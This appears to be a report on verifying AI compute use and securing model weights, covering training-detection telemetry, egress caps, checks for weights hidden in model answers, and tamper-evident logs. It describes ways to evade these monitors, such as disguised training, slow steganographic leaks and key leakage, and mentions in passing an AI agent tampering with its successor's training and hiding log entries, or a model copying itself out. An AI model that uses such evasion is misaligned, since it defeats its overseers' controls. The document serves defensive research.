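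The verifier can narrow the range by re-running the declared work and measuring how much energy it needs. This would cut the worst case from 116% to 34%, but only if the verifier could also tell how fast the operator's chips had been running. No method for checking that is ready for use, and without one the worst case stays at about 100%. Kimpson and colleagues get the worst case down to 5.9% by making further assumptions, including about the kind of work an operator would hide. They give no figure for a whole data centre. If 5.9% applied to the illustrative site of 100,000 chips, it would amount to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still more than four times the EU's figure.

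These results come from one chip model. Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from the chip's own counter, whereas a verifier would use an outside meter, which would add its own errors. A power meter therefore seems too imprecise to be the main instrument for counting operations.

### Recognising jobs by their signature

Power readings may be more useful for telling what kind of job a chip is running. In the third method Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier counts a chip-hour as accounted for if its physical signature matches that of a declared job. The signature might be a pattern in power use over time, or in the data going in and out. The verifier could learn what signature to expect by running the job on similar hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to finish a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and they want researchers to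 test how practical this would be.

Several tests in 2026 covered the simpler task of telling training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari used once-a-second readings of nine measures that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier that was right 98.2% of the time. Training is hard to disguise partly because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of data.

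Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. In the last round, they designed the disguises with access to the classifier's inner workings. The improved classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the training when it faced disguises of this kind that it had not seen before, but it detected at least 99.6% of jobs that used several chips at once. This is encouraging for verification, since a large training run needs thousands of chips.

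The two readers could share these measurements but would want different thresholds for acting on them. The classifier gives a probability that a chip is training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to investigate at a fairly low probability, to miss as little as possible, while a cloud provider would set a higher threshold to avoid bothering honest customers. The classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. As another illustration, at that rate a site with 100,000 chips and no training would have about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any moment.

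Cloud providers and outside inspectors also differ in how far they can trust the readings. A cloud provider controls the computers its customers rent, so a customer would find it difficult to falsify the readings. An operator under outside inspection controls its own computers, so Rahman and Tajdari's results would apply to it only if its chips had tamper-resistant counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signs of use that would remain available without trusted counters, such as changes in how long calculations and memory access take. These signs indicate how heavily somebody is using a chip and could supplement other evidence.

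Outside sensors avoid some of this difficulty. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of a single H200, a more recent Nvidia chip, and took ten million readings a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the detector on each one after it had learned from the other three. It still caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

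In Kimpson's supply-current experiment, the monitor also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference on the same chip, usually within three seconds.

A verifier is unlikely to get a probe onto every chip, so it may have to use a meter for a whole rack or building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this case. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Serving requests from many users produces no steady rhythm. The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so the paper uses a method that tracks it over time. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

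The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale experiments, a disguised model also needed 93% to 267% more computation to learn equally well, so an operator might be able to hide its training but would need about two to four times as many chip-hours. All the power readings in this study came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off an alarm.

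Together, these tests suggest that a verifier could enforce a rule against any large-scale training at a site. Most agreements would probably allow some training, however, and an undeclared run may look much like a declared one, so the verifier would have to match each run to a particular declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a scheme that attempts this with data traffic instead of power. The verifier hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves the data centre, and the operator must later show on request that its declared jobs correspond to that traffic.

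The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that models can increasingly gain capabilities from extra computation at run time, and that developers can do more by adapting existing models. The two kinds of work may also become harder for a classifier to tell apart. Rules might then have to cover inference too, and a verifier would need the totals again.

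### Chips that no log covers

Logs and meters at declared sites don't record what happens at undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to detect and operators can increasingly spread training over many locations. Chips come from a narrow supply chain. A verifier could count them as they leave the factory, or take stock of those already in use, and then track each one. The records it would need belong to manufacturers, distributors and buyers, so an operator's compute log could confirm only where some of the chips ended up.

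Even a small gap in those records could matter. If a verifier had traced 98% of, say, five million chips, 100,000 would remain untraced, as many as in the worked example above. Some gap is likely, because buyers acquired many chips before anyone was keeping track. Shavit expected these older chips to matter less as newer ones improved, but concluded that untracked chips set a minimum size for the training runs that a verifier can reliably detect.

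## Recording access to weights that can be copied

Weights are harder to account for than chips, because anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. The material balance that nuclear plants use to find missing material doesn't work for weights.

If an operator starts a month with 12 copies of a model's weights, makes no more, deletes none and counts 12 at the end, the material unaccounted for is zero. It would still be zero if someone had copied one of the files onto a drive and taken the drive out of the building, because the original file would still be there. A plutonium inventory can reveal a theft months later, but an inventory of weights can still be complete and correct after a theft. Evidence of the theft has to come from the copying itself or from the copy's route out of the building, and an operator that didn't record these at the time may be unable to reconstruct them.

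### Lawful copies and their descendants

Ordinary work also produces many copies of the weights. For example, a training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 of them. If the operator keeps only one a day, it still has 90, and the later ones may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The operator then copies the finished weights to backups and to each group of chips that will run the model. Engineers make compressed versions, which store each number in fewer bits so that the model fits on fewer chips. They also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose, and they may compress each fine-tuned version too.

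A hash identifies only exact copies of a model's weights. A compressed version that behaves almost exactly like the original has an unrelated hash, so a security team that searched its network for the original's hash would miss that version and any other altered copy.

The operator therefore needs a record of lineage that lists, for each new file, its hash, the parent's hash, the job that made it, the people who approved it and where it went. In the invented example from the first section, an entry might record that job Q-31 compressed checkpoint C-907 from 2 terabytes to 0.5 terabytes and stored the result in hall B. The security team would then know that hall B needs the same protection as the original store.

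A verifier would use the lineage to connect a model it has tested with the models in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists confirming that evaluators have the right model as one of the main difficulties when one country tests another's AI. It suggests running the test in a protected part of the chip, which could show that the code and weights are the same as in deployment. But if the operator compresses or fine-tunes the model after the test, the weights change, and the verifier needs the lineage entries that connect the tested version to the deployed one.

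The verifier could check some of those entries itself. Compression is usually a fixed calculation, so a trusted cluster could repeat it and compare the hashes. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, because chips can round the same sum differently when they add the numbers in a different order. The verifier might get an almost identical file with a different hash, and would have to decide how much difference to accept. An undeclared descendant wouldn't be in the record, and fine-tuning can take so few chip-hours that a balance of chip use would not reveal it either.

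The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training and found that the standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them. It also found no shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft, and concluded that developers have to improvise controls. Two developers might therefore count different things as a copy in the logs they give a verifier.

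### Keys, people and bytes

Operators can't detect a theft by counting copies of the weights, so they also have to count the events and people that make theft possible. Company security teams and outside verifiers would learn different things from each count.

| What to count | What it shows a security team | What it shows a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised copies and their lineage | Which files need protection | Whether a model in use descends from one that the verifier tested |
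| Uses of decryption keys | Any decryption that no approved job explains | Where the declared copies could run |
| People and programs with access | Whose activity to examine after an alarm | How many people would have to keep a violation secret |
| Bytes of egress | Whether enough data left to contain a full copy | The most that could have left through the links it can check |

If the operator stores its weights only in encrypted form, a thief who copies the file also needs the key. The key server's record then lists each time a copy became usable. On the invented night, the server released the key for C-907 at 02:14 because the training run restarted. If no job accounts for a key release, the security team should investigate, even if every copy is still in place.

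This record can miss copying, because a program that has already decrypted the weights into memory can copy them without requesting the key again. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this in hardware. It is a draft standard for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Each AI chip would keep its keys in a store that the computer around it can't reach, and would decrypt the weights only inside the chip. A list of the chips that received a key would then be close to a list of the places where the protected copy could run. Chips on sale don't yet meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the computer's main processor for part of their isolation, and manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks.

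Even perfect key records would give a verifier less assurance than they give a security team. The operator trained the model, so it may have kept a copy of the weights from before it encrypted them. No key server would record the use of that copy. The verifier would have to rely on the balance of chip use, which limits where any copy could run on a large scale.

The list of people with access is useful mainly when it is short. It also has to include programs and AI agents, since the draft standard treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though this first version contains no measures specific to that threat. Two-person approval would force a thief to find an accomplice. It wouldn't stop managers who were breaking an agreement, just as it wouldn't at a nuclear plant. The number of people involved still matters to a verifier, because a violation is harder to keep secret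 when it needs more people, and *Mechanisms to Verify* expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective.

### What a cap on egress adds

A model stored in a 1-terabyte file (8 × 10^12 bits) would take 80 seconds to leave over a link of 100 gigabits per second, and would probably be gone before anyone had read a security alert. If a device on the link limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 93 days.

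A log of egress depends on someone recording every transfer and someone else noticing the suspicious one. A cap on the transfer rate works even if both fail. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap built into hardware so that it would prevent the theft of weights even when nobody detects the attempt. At 1 megabit per second, at most 10.8 gigabytes could leave in a day, or about 1% of the illustrative file.

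A cap could also give a verifier evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's log. If inspectors examined the device, sealed it and found the seal intact 30 days later, they would know that at most 324 gigabytes had left through that link, too little for a complete copy of the file.

But the model's answers have to be sent out too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a group of 72 chips running a large language model produces about 1.4 megabytes of text a second. That rate is more than ten times the illustrative cap and adds up to a terabyte in about eight days. A service with a hundred such groups would send out a terabyte of legitimate answers in under two hours.

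*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post, is more optimistic about the most powerful models. It predicts that such a model's total lifetime output probably won't exceed the size of its weights by more than a few orders of magnitude. Even so, if the output were a thousand times the size of the weights, a thief could copy the weights out using only 0.1% of that volume. The post also suggests shrinking the output by placing a weaker model, whose theft the operator could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts most of what the stronger one will write, so less data has to cross.

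A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop weights from leaving by other routes. Under the draft standard, large transfers between protected sites would travel on encrypted drives, so the operator would need custody records for drives that leave the building with approval. Compression would also make copying over the network faster. If engineers had compressed the illustrative weights to a quarter of their size, the copy would take 23 days rather than 93. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that a valuable training technique may be only a couple of lines of code, which no practical cap would delay.

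Limits on data traffic could also help verifiers, because large-scale training requires groups of chips to exchange far more data than inference does. A limit between the groups could therefore prevent training while allowing inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two computers with two Nvidia chips each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the computers. Generating images, the most demanding of the three kinds of inference they tried, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would have kept the training from finishing in a reasonable time. The limit also worked against a training method designed to exchange less data, though they consider further progress in such methods the main threat to the idea.

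They argue that work on these limits and work on weight security can help each other. The equipment could well be similar, but it would have to go in different places. A security team puts its cap around the whole area that holds the weights, while a verifier puts limits between groups of chips inside it. The two uses also conflict when a model is loaded onto the chips. In the experiment, loading broke the 1-megabyte limit, so the verifier would have to make an exception for it. But a complete set of weights moving across the network is what the security team most wants to watch.

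### Checking answers for hidden weights

An attacker who controls the server running a model could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers through small choices of wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to detect this. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get almost the same answer.

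The operator logs every prompt, answer and seed, and the model version. A separate, trusted server then picks answers at random and checks whether the model would have chosen the tokens in them. The server can process a whole prompt and answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating text token by token.

The match isn't perfect, again because chips round numbers differently. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could reasonably have come out another way, and an attacker has to hide the data within that leeway to avoid detection. For an open model with 30 billion parameters, the checks cut the amount an attacker could leak by more than 99.5%. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

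The difference matters a lot for a service that produces millions of answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four models and found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of honest answers. The 2025 paper left operators to decide how to combine results from many tokens. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token that the 2025 paper's rule classed as dangerous, at least 98% of honest runs of 250 answers produced a false alarm.

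Their alternative works like a series of small bets that the server is cheating. The stake grows when mismatches are more common or more surprising than in a sample of honest answers, and shrinks otherwise. An alarm goes off if the stake reaches 200 times its starting value. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the prompts, model and software stay like those in the honest sample. In their tests, the method raised no false alarms and caught a simple attack every time, usually within 6 to 14 answers.

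A better-informed attacker who leaked more slowly could still escape detection. On one of the models, the method never detected a leak of about 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, a service producing a trillion tokens a day would need about nine months to leak the illustrative terabyte, even if every token contributed. Leaking a 256-bit decryption key, however, would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Checking answers can therefore slow the theft of weights considerably, but it may not protect the keys that decrypt them.

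A verifier could also use this record. By re-running a sample of the logged answers, it could confirm that the declared model produced them and that some of the site's chip-hours went to the declared inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe proposals in which a verifier would do much the same using its own network taps. The operator has its own reason to keep such a log, because the checks also reveal software faults.

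The 2025 design assumes an honest checking server, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed and a secret method of choosing the sample. A company's security team can arrange all three itself, but an outside verifier would have to rely on the operator for them unless it installed its own tap, chose the sample and did the checking on a trusted cluster. The log also contains customers' prompts, which the verifier doesn't need to read. A perfect match shows only which model gave the answers. It doesn't rule out weights leaving by another route, and an operator that wanted to send its own weights to an undeclared site would have little reason to hide them in a chatbot's replies.

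### What developers have committed to

There is little public evidence about developers' own practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's aim of limiting the number of people who can access weights on their own authority. Researchers would train and test models through interfaces, without handling the weights directly, and the company would then strengthen those interfaces against attack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures include egress limits.

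Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing RAND's level 2 and moving into level 3, though some were still well below that. She also said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, where a central log might miss them. These were her impressions from working with the companies, and practice may have changed since.

Under the draft standard for level 5, two people would have to authorise any operation on the most sensitive weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group. The weights would stay in what the draft calls weight enclaves. Each enclave would occupy a single building, on a network with no outside connection, and would run only software that the operator had tested and signed. At least two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone was in the surrounding secure area.

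The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading developers. The task force thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions but does not claim that they endorse the draft. The draft is version 0.1 and concentrates on requirements that take years to meet, such as those for buildings and chips. According to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme, the team is now building mock level 5 data centres in coordination with developers.

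Important pieces are still missing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's remaining work by importance, based on consultation with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Protecting weights while chips are using them came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing them came eighth. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link between sites can be secure against a state. If no link can be, training one model across several sites may become impractical.

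A verifier would benefit from much of this. Weights that stay in a few buildings with few exits are easier to watch than weights on laptops, although the encryption and shielding that keep spies out would also obstruct a verifier's instruments. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves each site. That may be reasonable for catching thieves, but a verifier would need an independent approver.

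Level 5 may also not suit a model that the public can use. The draft covers training and internal use, and its network has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could continue to offer inference at all at this level. An operator that also serves customers might have to keep some copies of the weights under weaker protection, with different records for each group of copies.

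### Claims that a log can support

Someone with the right records can check whether certain accounts read a certain file. The storage system's entry should match the key server's, the scheduler should show a job that needed the file, and network records should show a transfer of about the right size. If the operator controls these sources, they could all be wrong together, but the reads at least leave traces in known places.

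An access log cannot prove that no other copy of the weights exists, however many clean entries it contains, because it covers only the systems connected to it. It would not show a copy on a drive in someone's desk, for example. Finding one undeclared copy would be enough to disprove the claim.

Deletion is hard to verify for the same reason. If an agreement required an operator to destroy a model, inspectors could watch the operator wipe every file listed in the lineage record. The operator could also destroy the decryption key, which would make every encrypted copy useless, including stolen ones. But the verifier would still need to know that nobody had kept an unencrypted copy of the weights or another copy of the key, and a 256-bit key is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

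This matters less to a security team, which can act on a suspicion without proving it. If the team thinks a key has leaked, it can re-encrypt the weights with a new key. A verifier has to reach a conclusion that other parties will accept, so an agreement would do better to rely on claims the verifier can test. A rule that a model may run only on declared chips is more practical than a rule that no other copies may exist, because running a large model for many users requires chips, power and network traffic that somebody might detect. Under either rule, someone could still use a hidden copy on a small scale.

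### Abilities that leave through the answers

A competitor may be able to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the existing model's answers. The new model may fall short of the original, but it can cost much less to develop. Partly for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets that level 5 should protect.

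The weight-access log would show nothing unusual, because the server reads the weights just as it does for any customer. Checks for hidden data wouldn't help either, since every answer is genuine. An egress cap would offer little more protection. For example, ten million answers of 2 kilobytes each total 20 gigabytes, or 2% of a 1-terabyte file, and could pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in under two days. The security team would have to examine customer accounts instead, looking for signs such as groups of accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions.

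If an agreement restricted one of an operator's models, the operator could also distil it by training a successor on that model's answers. The successor's weights would have no parent file in the lineage record, so the record would have to list both the files each new model started from and the models whose answers were in its training data. The operator could leave out the source model, but training the successor would still take chip-hours, which would be part of the verifier's other balance.

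## Making the record hard for its keeper to falsify

Both logs are useful only if their entries are true, and the people best placed to falsify them are the ones who keep them.

### Who would want a false entry

An employee who steals the weights wants to hide one or two lines of the weight-access log. The operator wants to keep those lines and will pay for people and equipment to protect them. An operator facing a verifier may want to hide a whole training run. That would take thousands of false or missing lines in the records from the scheduler, the storage system and the chips' telemetry, but the operator controls all of these, so it wouldn't have to break into anything.

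Some people could act either as insiders or as part of a cheating operator. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They discuss tampering with models rather than logs, but the same powers would help with both. An executive who falsifies the record against the company's wishes is an insider, but if the rest of the management agrees to it, the operator itself is cheating.

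Banerjee and Aarne also count AI agents among the possible attackers. An agent with goals its developers didn't intend might tamper with the training of its successor, and it would have a reason to hide the entries that show it. Operators can treat such an agent much like a dishonest employee, provided it doesn't also maintain the logging software. That condition may become harder to meet as companies hand more of their engineering to agents.

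The hardest case is a host state that helps the operator. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, assumes that a government and all its domestic companies may be colluding against a foreign verifier. If one of those companies designs or makes the chips, the verifier can't trust measurements from inside them. Cankaya also assumes that the verifier may be trying to steal the operator's secrets, so an honest operator would have good reason to be wary of the verifier's equipment, and its objections wouldn't show that it was cheating.

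States under nuclear safeguards also had reasons to cheat. But the IAEA can seal and measure plutonium, while chip-hours leave little behind to inspect, and a program can write thousands of consistent false entries almost as easily as one. Competition gives private AI companies another reason to cheat, so a regulator can't safely assume they will follow government policy. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as one precedent for abuse by powerful managers.

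### Recording less instead of lying

Rather than falsify its records, an operator that fears what they could reveal can record less or delete them sooner, and both may be legal.

There is good evidence that companies keep damaging findings out of their records after cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which drew on interviews with lawyers and with security, risk and insurance professionals, found that lawyers often run a company's response to a breach, partly because legal privilege may then keep the findings out of court. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers said they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that investigators are often told to leave out remarks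 about best practice. As a result, companies learn less from attacks and are less able to prevent the next one.

The pressure has probably not eased since. The law firm Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) advises that courts have increasingly reduced the protection of reports by outside investigators. Circulating a report widely can weaken the claim to privilege, and giving the report to a third party such as an insurer can end that claim. A verifier might count as a third party too. If so, a company's lawyers would want to keep candid analysis out of any record the verifier could read.

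This evidence concerns reports that people write after a breach. Lawyers don't edit a scheduler's entries line by line, so the effect on automatic logs may be smaller. But lawyers can influence which events a company logs and how long it keeps the logs. Research on air pollution also suggests that automatic instruments alone don't solve the problem.

Local governments in the United States run many of the monitors that show whether their own air meets federal standards. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of deliberately shutting down during a traffic jam in 2013. The monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. The pattern can't prove intent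 at any one monitor, but it shows why a verifier should look at when a log has gaps as well as how many it has. An hour without telemetry is more suspicious if the site was drawing full power at the time.

Cost is a weak excuse for deleting records early. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a large model processes costs about 0.01% or less of what it costs to run the model on that data. For example, a group of chips that writes 1.4 megabytes of text a second would produce about 22 terabytes in half a year. That would fit on 11 drives, costing about $1,000 at the price Baker and colleagues use.

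Privacy is a better reason to limit how long data is kept. Prompts can include medical or classified information, and some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data kept. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data for perhaps a few days if the verifier finds no discrepancy. Alternatively, the operator could give the verifier hashes of all the data, and the verifier could pick at random which items the operator must keep. Either approach would suit a verifier that checks promptly, but a security team that discovers a theft after three months would want a longer record. Cankaya notes that even the top level of a US federal logging rule required civilian agencies to keep full recordings of network traffic for only 72 hours, and that the government replaced the rule in May 2026.

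### Protecting honest reports

A law could make it less risky for operators to be candid about their failures by protecting their own analysis of them. Kosseff (2016) points out that US courts do not protect the work of cybersecurity professionals in this way by default. To be useful, the protection would have to continue after an operator shares its analysis, since companies now keep their findings to themselves partly to preserve legal privilege. It would also have to exclude the underlying log entries. Otherwise an operator could report a forbidden run and then argue that nobody may use the evidence of it.

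The law could also protect whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager tells her to switch off a log knows something that a verifier can't learn from the log. Baker and colleagues propose that operators regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could also check the operator's declarations about their work against what they actually did. The operator and verifier would agree in advance on what employees may disclose.

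Many people might be able to report wrongdoing. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. They also note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips, and that such tips contributed to about $2 billion in fines in 2023. But a state could restrict a forbidden project to a few loyal people, and AI may reduce the number of engineers such a project needs. Protected reporting is cheap and could start quickly, but a verifier can't know how strongly a lack of reports indicates compliance.

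### Whom each technical defence stops

Technical defences range from rules inside the company to instruments that the verifier controls. They protect against different people.

| Defence | Dishonest employee or AI agent | Dishonest management | Management with help from the host state and chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate log administrators | Stops someone acting alone | No protection | No protection |
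| Hash-chained log that the operator keeps | Exposes edits, unless the culprit can rebuild the chain | No protection | No protection |
| Commitments lodged outside | Expose later edits | Expose later edits, but not false or missing first entries | The same, if the recipient is beyond the state's control |
| Independent witness | Provides a second record | Provides a second record, unless the operator wins the witness over | Useful only if the witness is beyond the state's control |
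| Attestation | Exposes altered software | Makes tampering harder, if the chip's security holds | Little protection |
| Verifier's sensors and network taps | Provide a second record | Expose false or missing entries about whatever they cover | The same, if the verifier can guard them |

The oldest of these measures is to put the log under administrators who can't run training jobs or read weights. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the US government's catalogue of security controls includes both this separation of duties and the protection of audit records against unauthorised changes and deletion. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar measures for training data, such as write-once storage and requiring several people to approve changes. Like separated duties at a nuclear plant, these measures don't restrain top management.

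An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or remove them. Operators can strengthen it by linking the entries in a chain of hashes:

Hash of entry n = hash function (text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

In the first section's invented example, the door control recorded someone entering storage hall B at 02:31. If that person later deleted the line from the log, the hashes of all later entries would no longer match. But an administrator with full control of the log could recalculate those hashes in moments, and the chain would look consistent again.

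To prevent this, the operator can lodge the latest hash with an outsider as a commitment, say every hour. Once the outsider has the 03:00 hash, nobody can remove the 02:31 line without causing a mismatch. Only entries made since the last lodged hash can still be changed without detection. Half a year of hourly 32-byte hashes takes up only about 140 kilobytes. The lodged hashes would help a security team and a verifier equally, and they are probably the easiest part of the record for them to share.

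Few systems for AI agents protect their records against tampering. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs by four levels of protection: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### False and missing first entries

A commitment does not ensure that an entry was true when it was first recorded. If the managers had configured the scheduler to record a forbidden run under the name T-118, the chain would preserve the false name, and the outsider's hash would always match it.

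Missing entries cause the same problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that compares two operators, one that obeyed the rules and one that broke them once and left the event out. If both hand over the same signed entries and commitments, every check gives the same result for both. An auditor who has only this material therefore can't conclude that no violation occurred. Proving a violation can be much easier, because one authentic entry may be enough if the auditor also has a complete list of what the rules allowed.

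The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the records of AI agents. Checks on a hash-chained log kept by the agents' own software revealed none of them, while checks on a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. This was a small test of software rather than of a data centre, but the result fits the proof. Even an outside log will have gaps if any action can bypass it.

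The outsider also has to remain independent. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied a Chinese reform that transferred air monitoring stations from local governments to private firms. The central government chose the firms, so local governments couldn't hire lenient monitors, but they could still buy other services from the firms. Their conference slides of the same title (2026) show that a firm's chance of winning such contracts from a government it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these purchases, the stations reported 6% less fine-particle pollution, while satellite data showed no change.

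An agreement on AI could therefore bar witnesses from doing other business with the operators they watch. It would also need a measurement that neither the operator nor the witness can influence, like the satellite data. Without that data, people could have taken the fall in reported pollution as evidence that the air was cleaner.

### Chips that sign their own records

Attestation is meant to make the first entry trustworthy by having the chip produce it. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software, and the chip uses an internal private key to sign statements about what is running. Baker and colleagues describe how chips could also sign a certificate for each job, linking a model to the code and data that produced it. Secure boot might also prevent the operator from deleting certificates or running jobs without them, which would address missing entries as well as false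 ones.

In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) argues that operators should treat verifiability as part of security. By verifiability, Aarne means that third parties can check an operator's claims about how a data centre is set up and what it is doing. Existing chips can already prove their make and software version, and some can prove which code is running in a protected area. Aarne would extend these checks to the whole data centre and add access controls that outsiders can verify and tamper-evident cameras whose images they can see.

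Aarne's case for a shared record is partly commercial. Customers would have more reason to trust the data centre, an operator could continuously prove to a regulator that it was meeting its security duties, and companies could deploy their models abroad more safely. The same equipment might later serve an international agreement. Aarne says further research and precise standards are still needed, since governments can't require or negotiate about something nobody has defined.

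The argument is convincing for a customer or regulator who trusts the chip's supplier, because a thief who altered the software would find it hard to produce a valid signature. It is much weaker between rival states. The supplier normally decides which system software a chip will accept, so a host state with influence over the supplier could get it to approve software that signs false statements. Baker and colleagues suggest giving that authority to the verifier, but this wouldn't remove a flaw that the supplier had built into the chip, and the chip's own signature is no evidence that it lacks one.

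The verifier could take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and compare them with the published design. That would be slow and expensive, and it could still miss a flaw. Cankaya describes research in which a hidden flaw was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

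Attestation is also vulnerable to ordinary security flaws. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel listed 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Some flaws cannot be fixed after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion at the price that Baker and colleagues assume. A rival state would therefore want a record from some other source, but attestation is still worth having for security and domestic regulation.

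### Recording the traffic instead

Cankaya's design gets that record from network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. It places one on every connection between a group of AI servers and the outside world to capture prompts, answers, files and administrators' commands. This evidence is then judged elsewhere, and the design needs no digital chip that both sides trust.

The tap splits the stream into chunks without interpreting it, hashes each one and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the content and writes a manifest, a list that matches ranges of hashes to jobs. The verifier can later demand the content behind any hash. If the operator can't produce it, or if it doesn't match the hash, the operator fails the check. If it does match, both sides still have to examine it without exposing secrets, which is a separate problem.

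Each side has to make sure that the other isn't misusing the tap. Glass splitters give the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. They contain no electronics, and both sides can inspect them under a microscope. The operator recalculates the hashes and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen data, so each side records when the hashes arrive. The operator also retransmits the signal through its own equipment to remove anything hidden in the light or the timing. The verifier uses another splitter to confirm that the hashes came through unchanged.

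The commitment now covers a traffic record that the operator didn't write and can no longer alter. The operator can still put a false description in the manifest, but the description has to fit that record. A hidden job would also be of little use unless its results could leave the servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, aims to ensure that no results of undisclosed work can get out unnoticed through the tapped cables.

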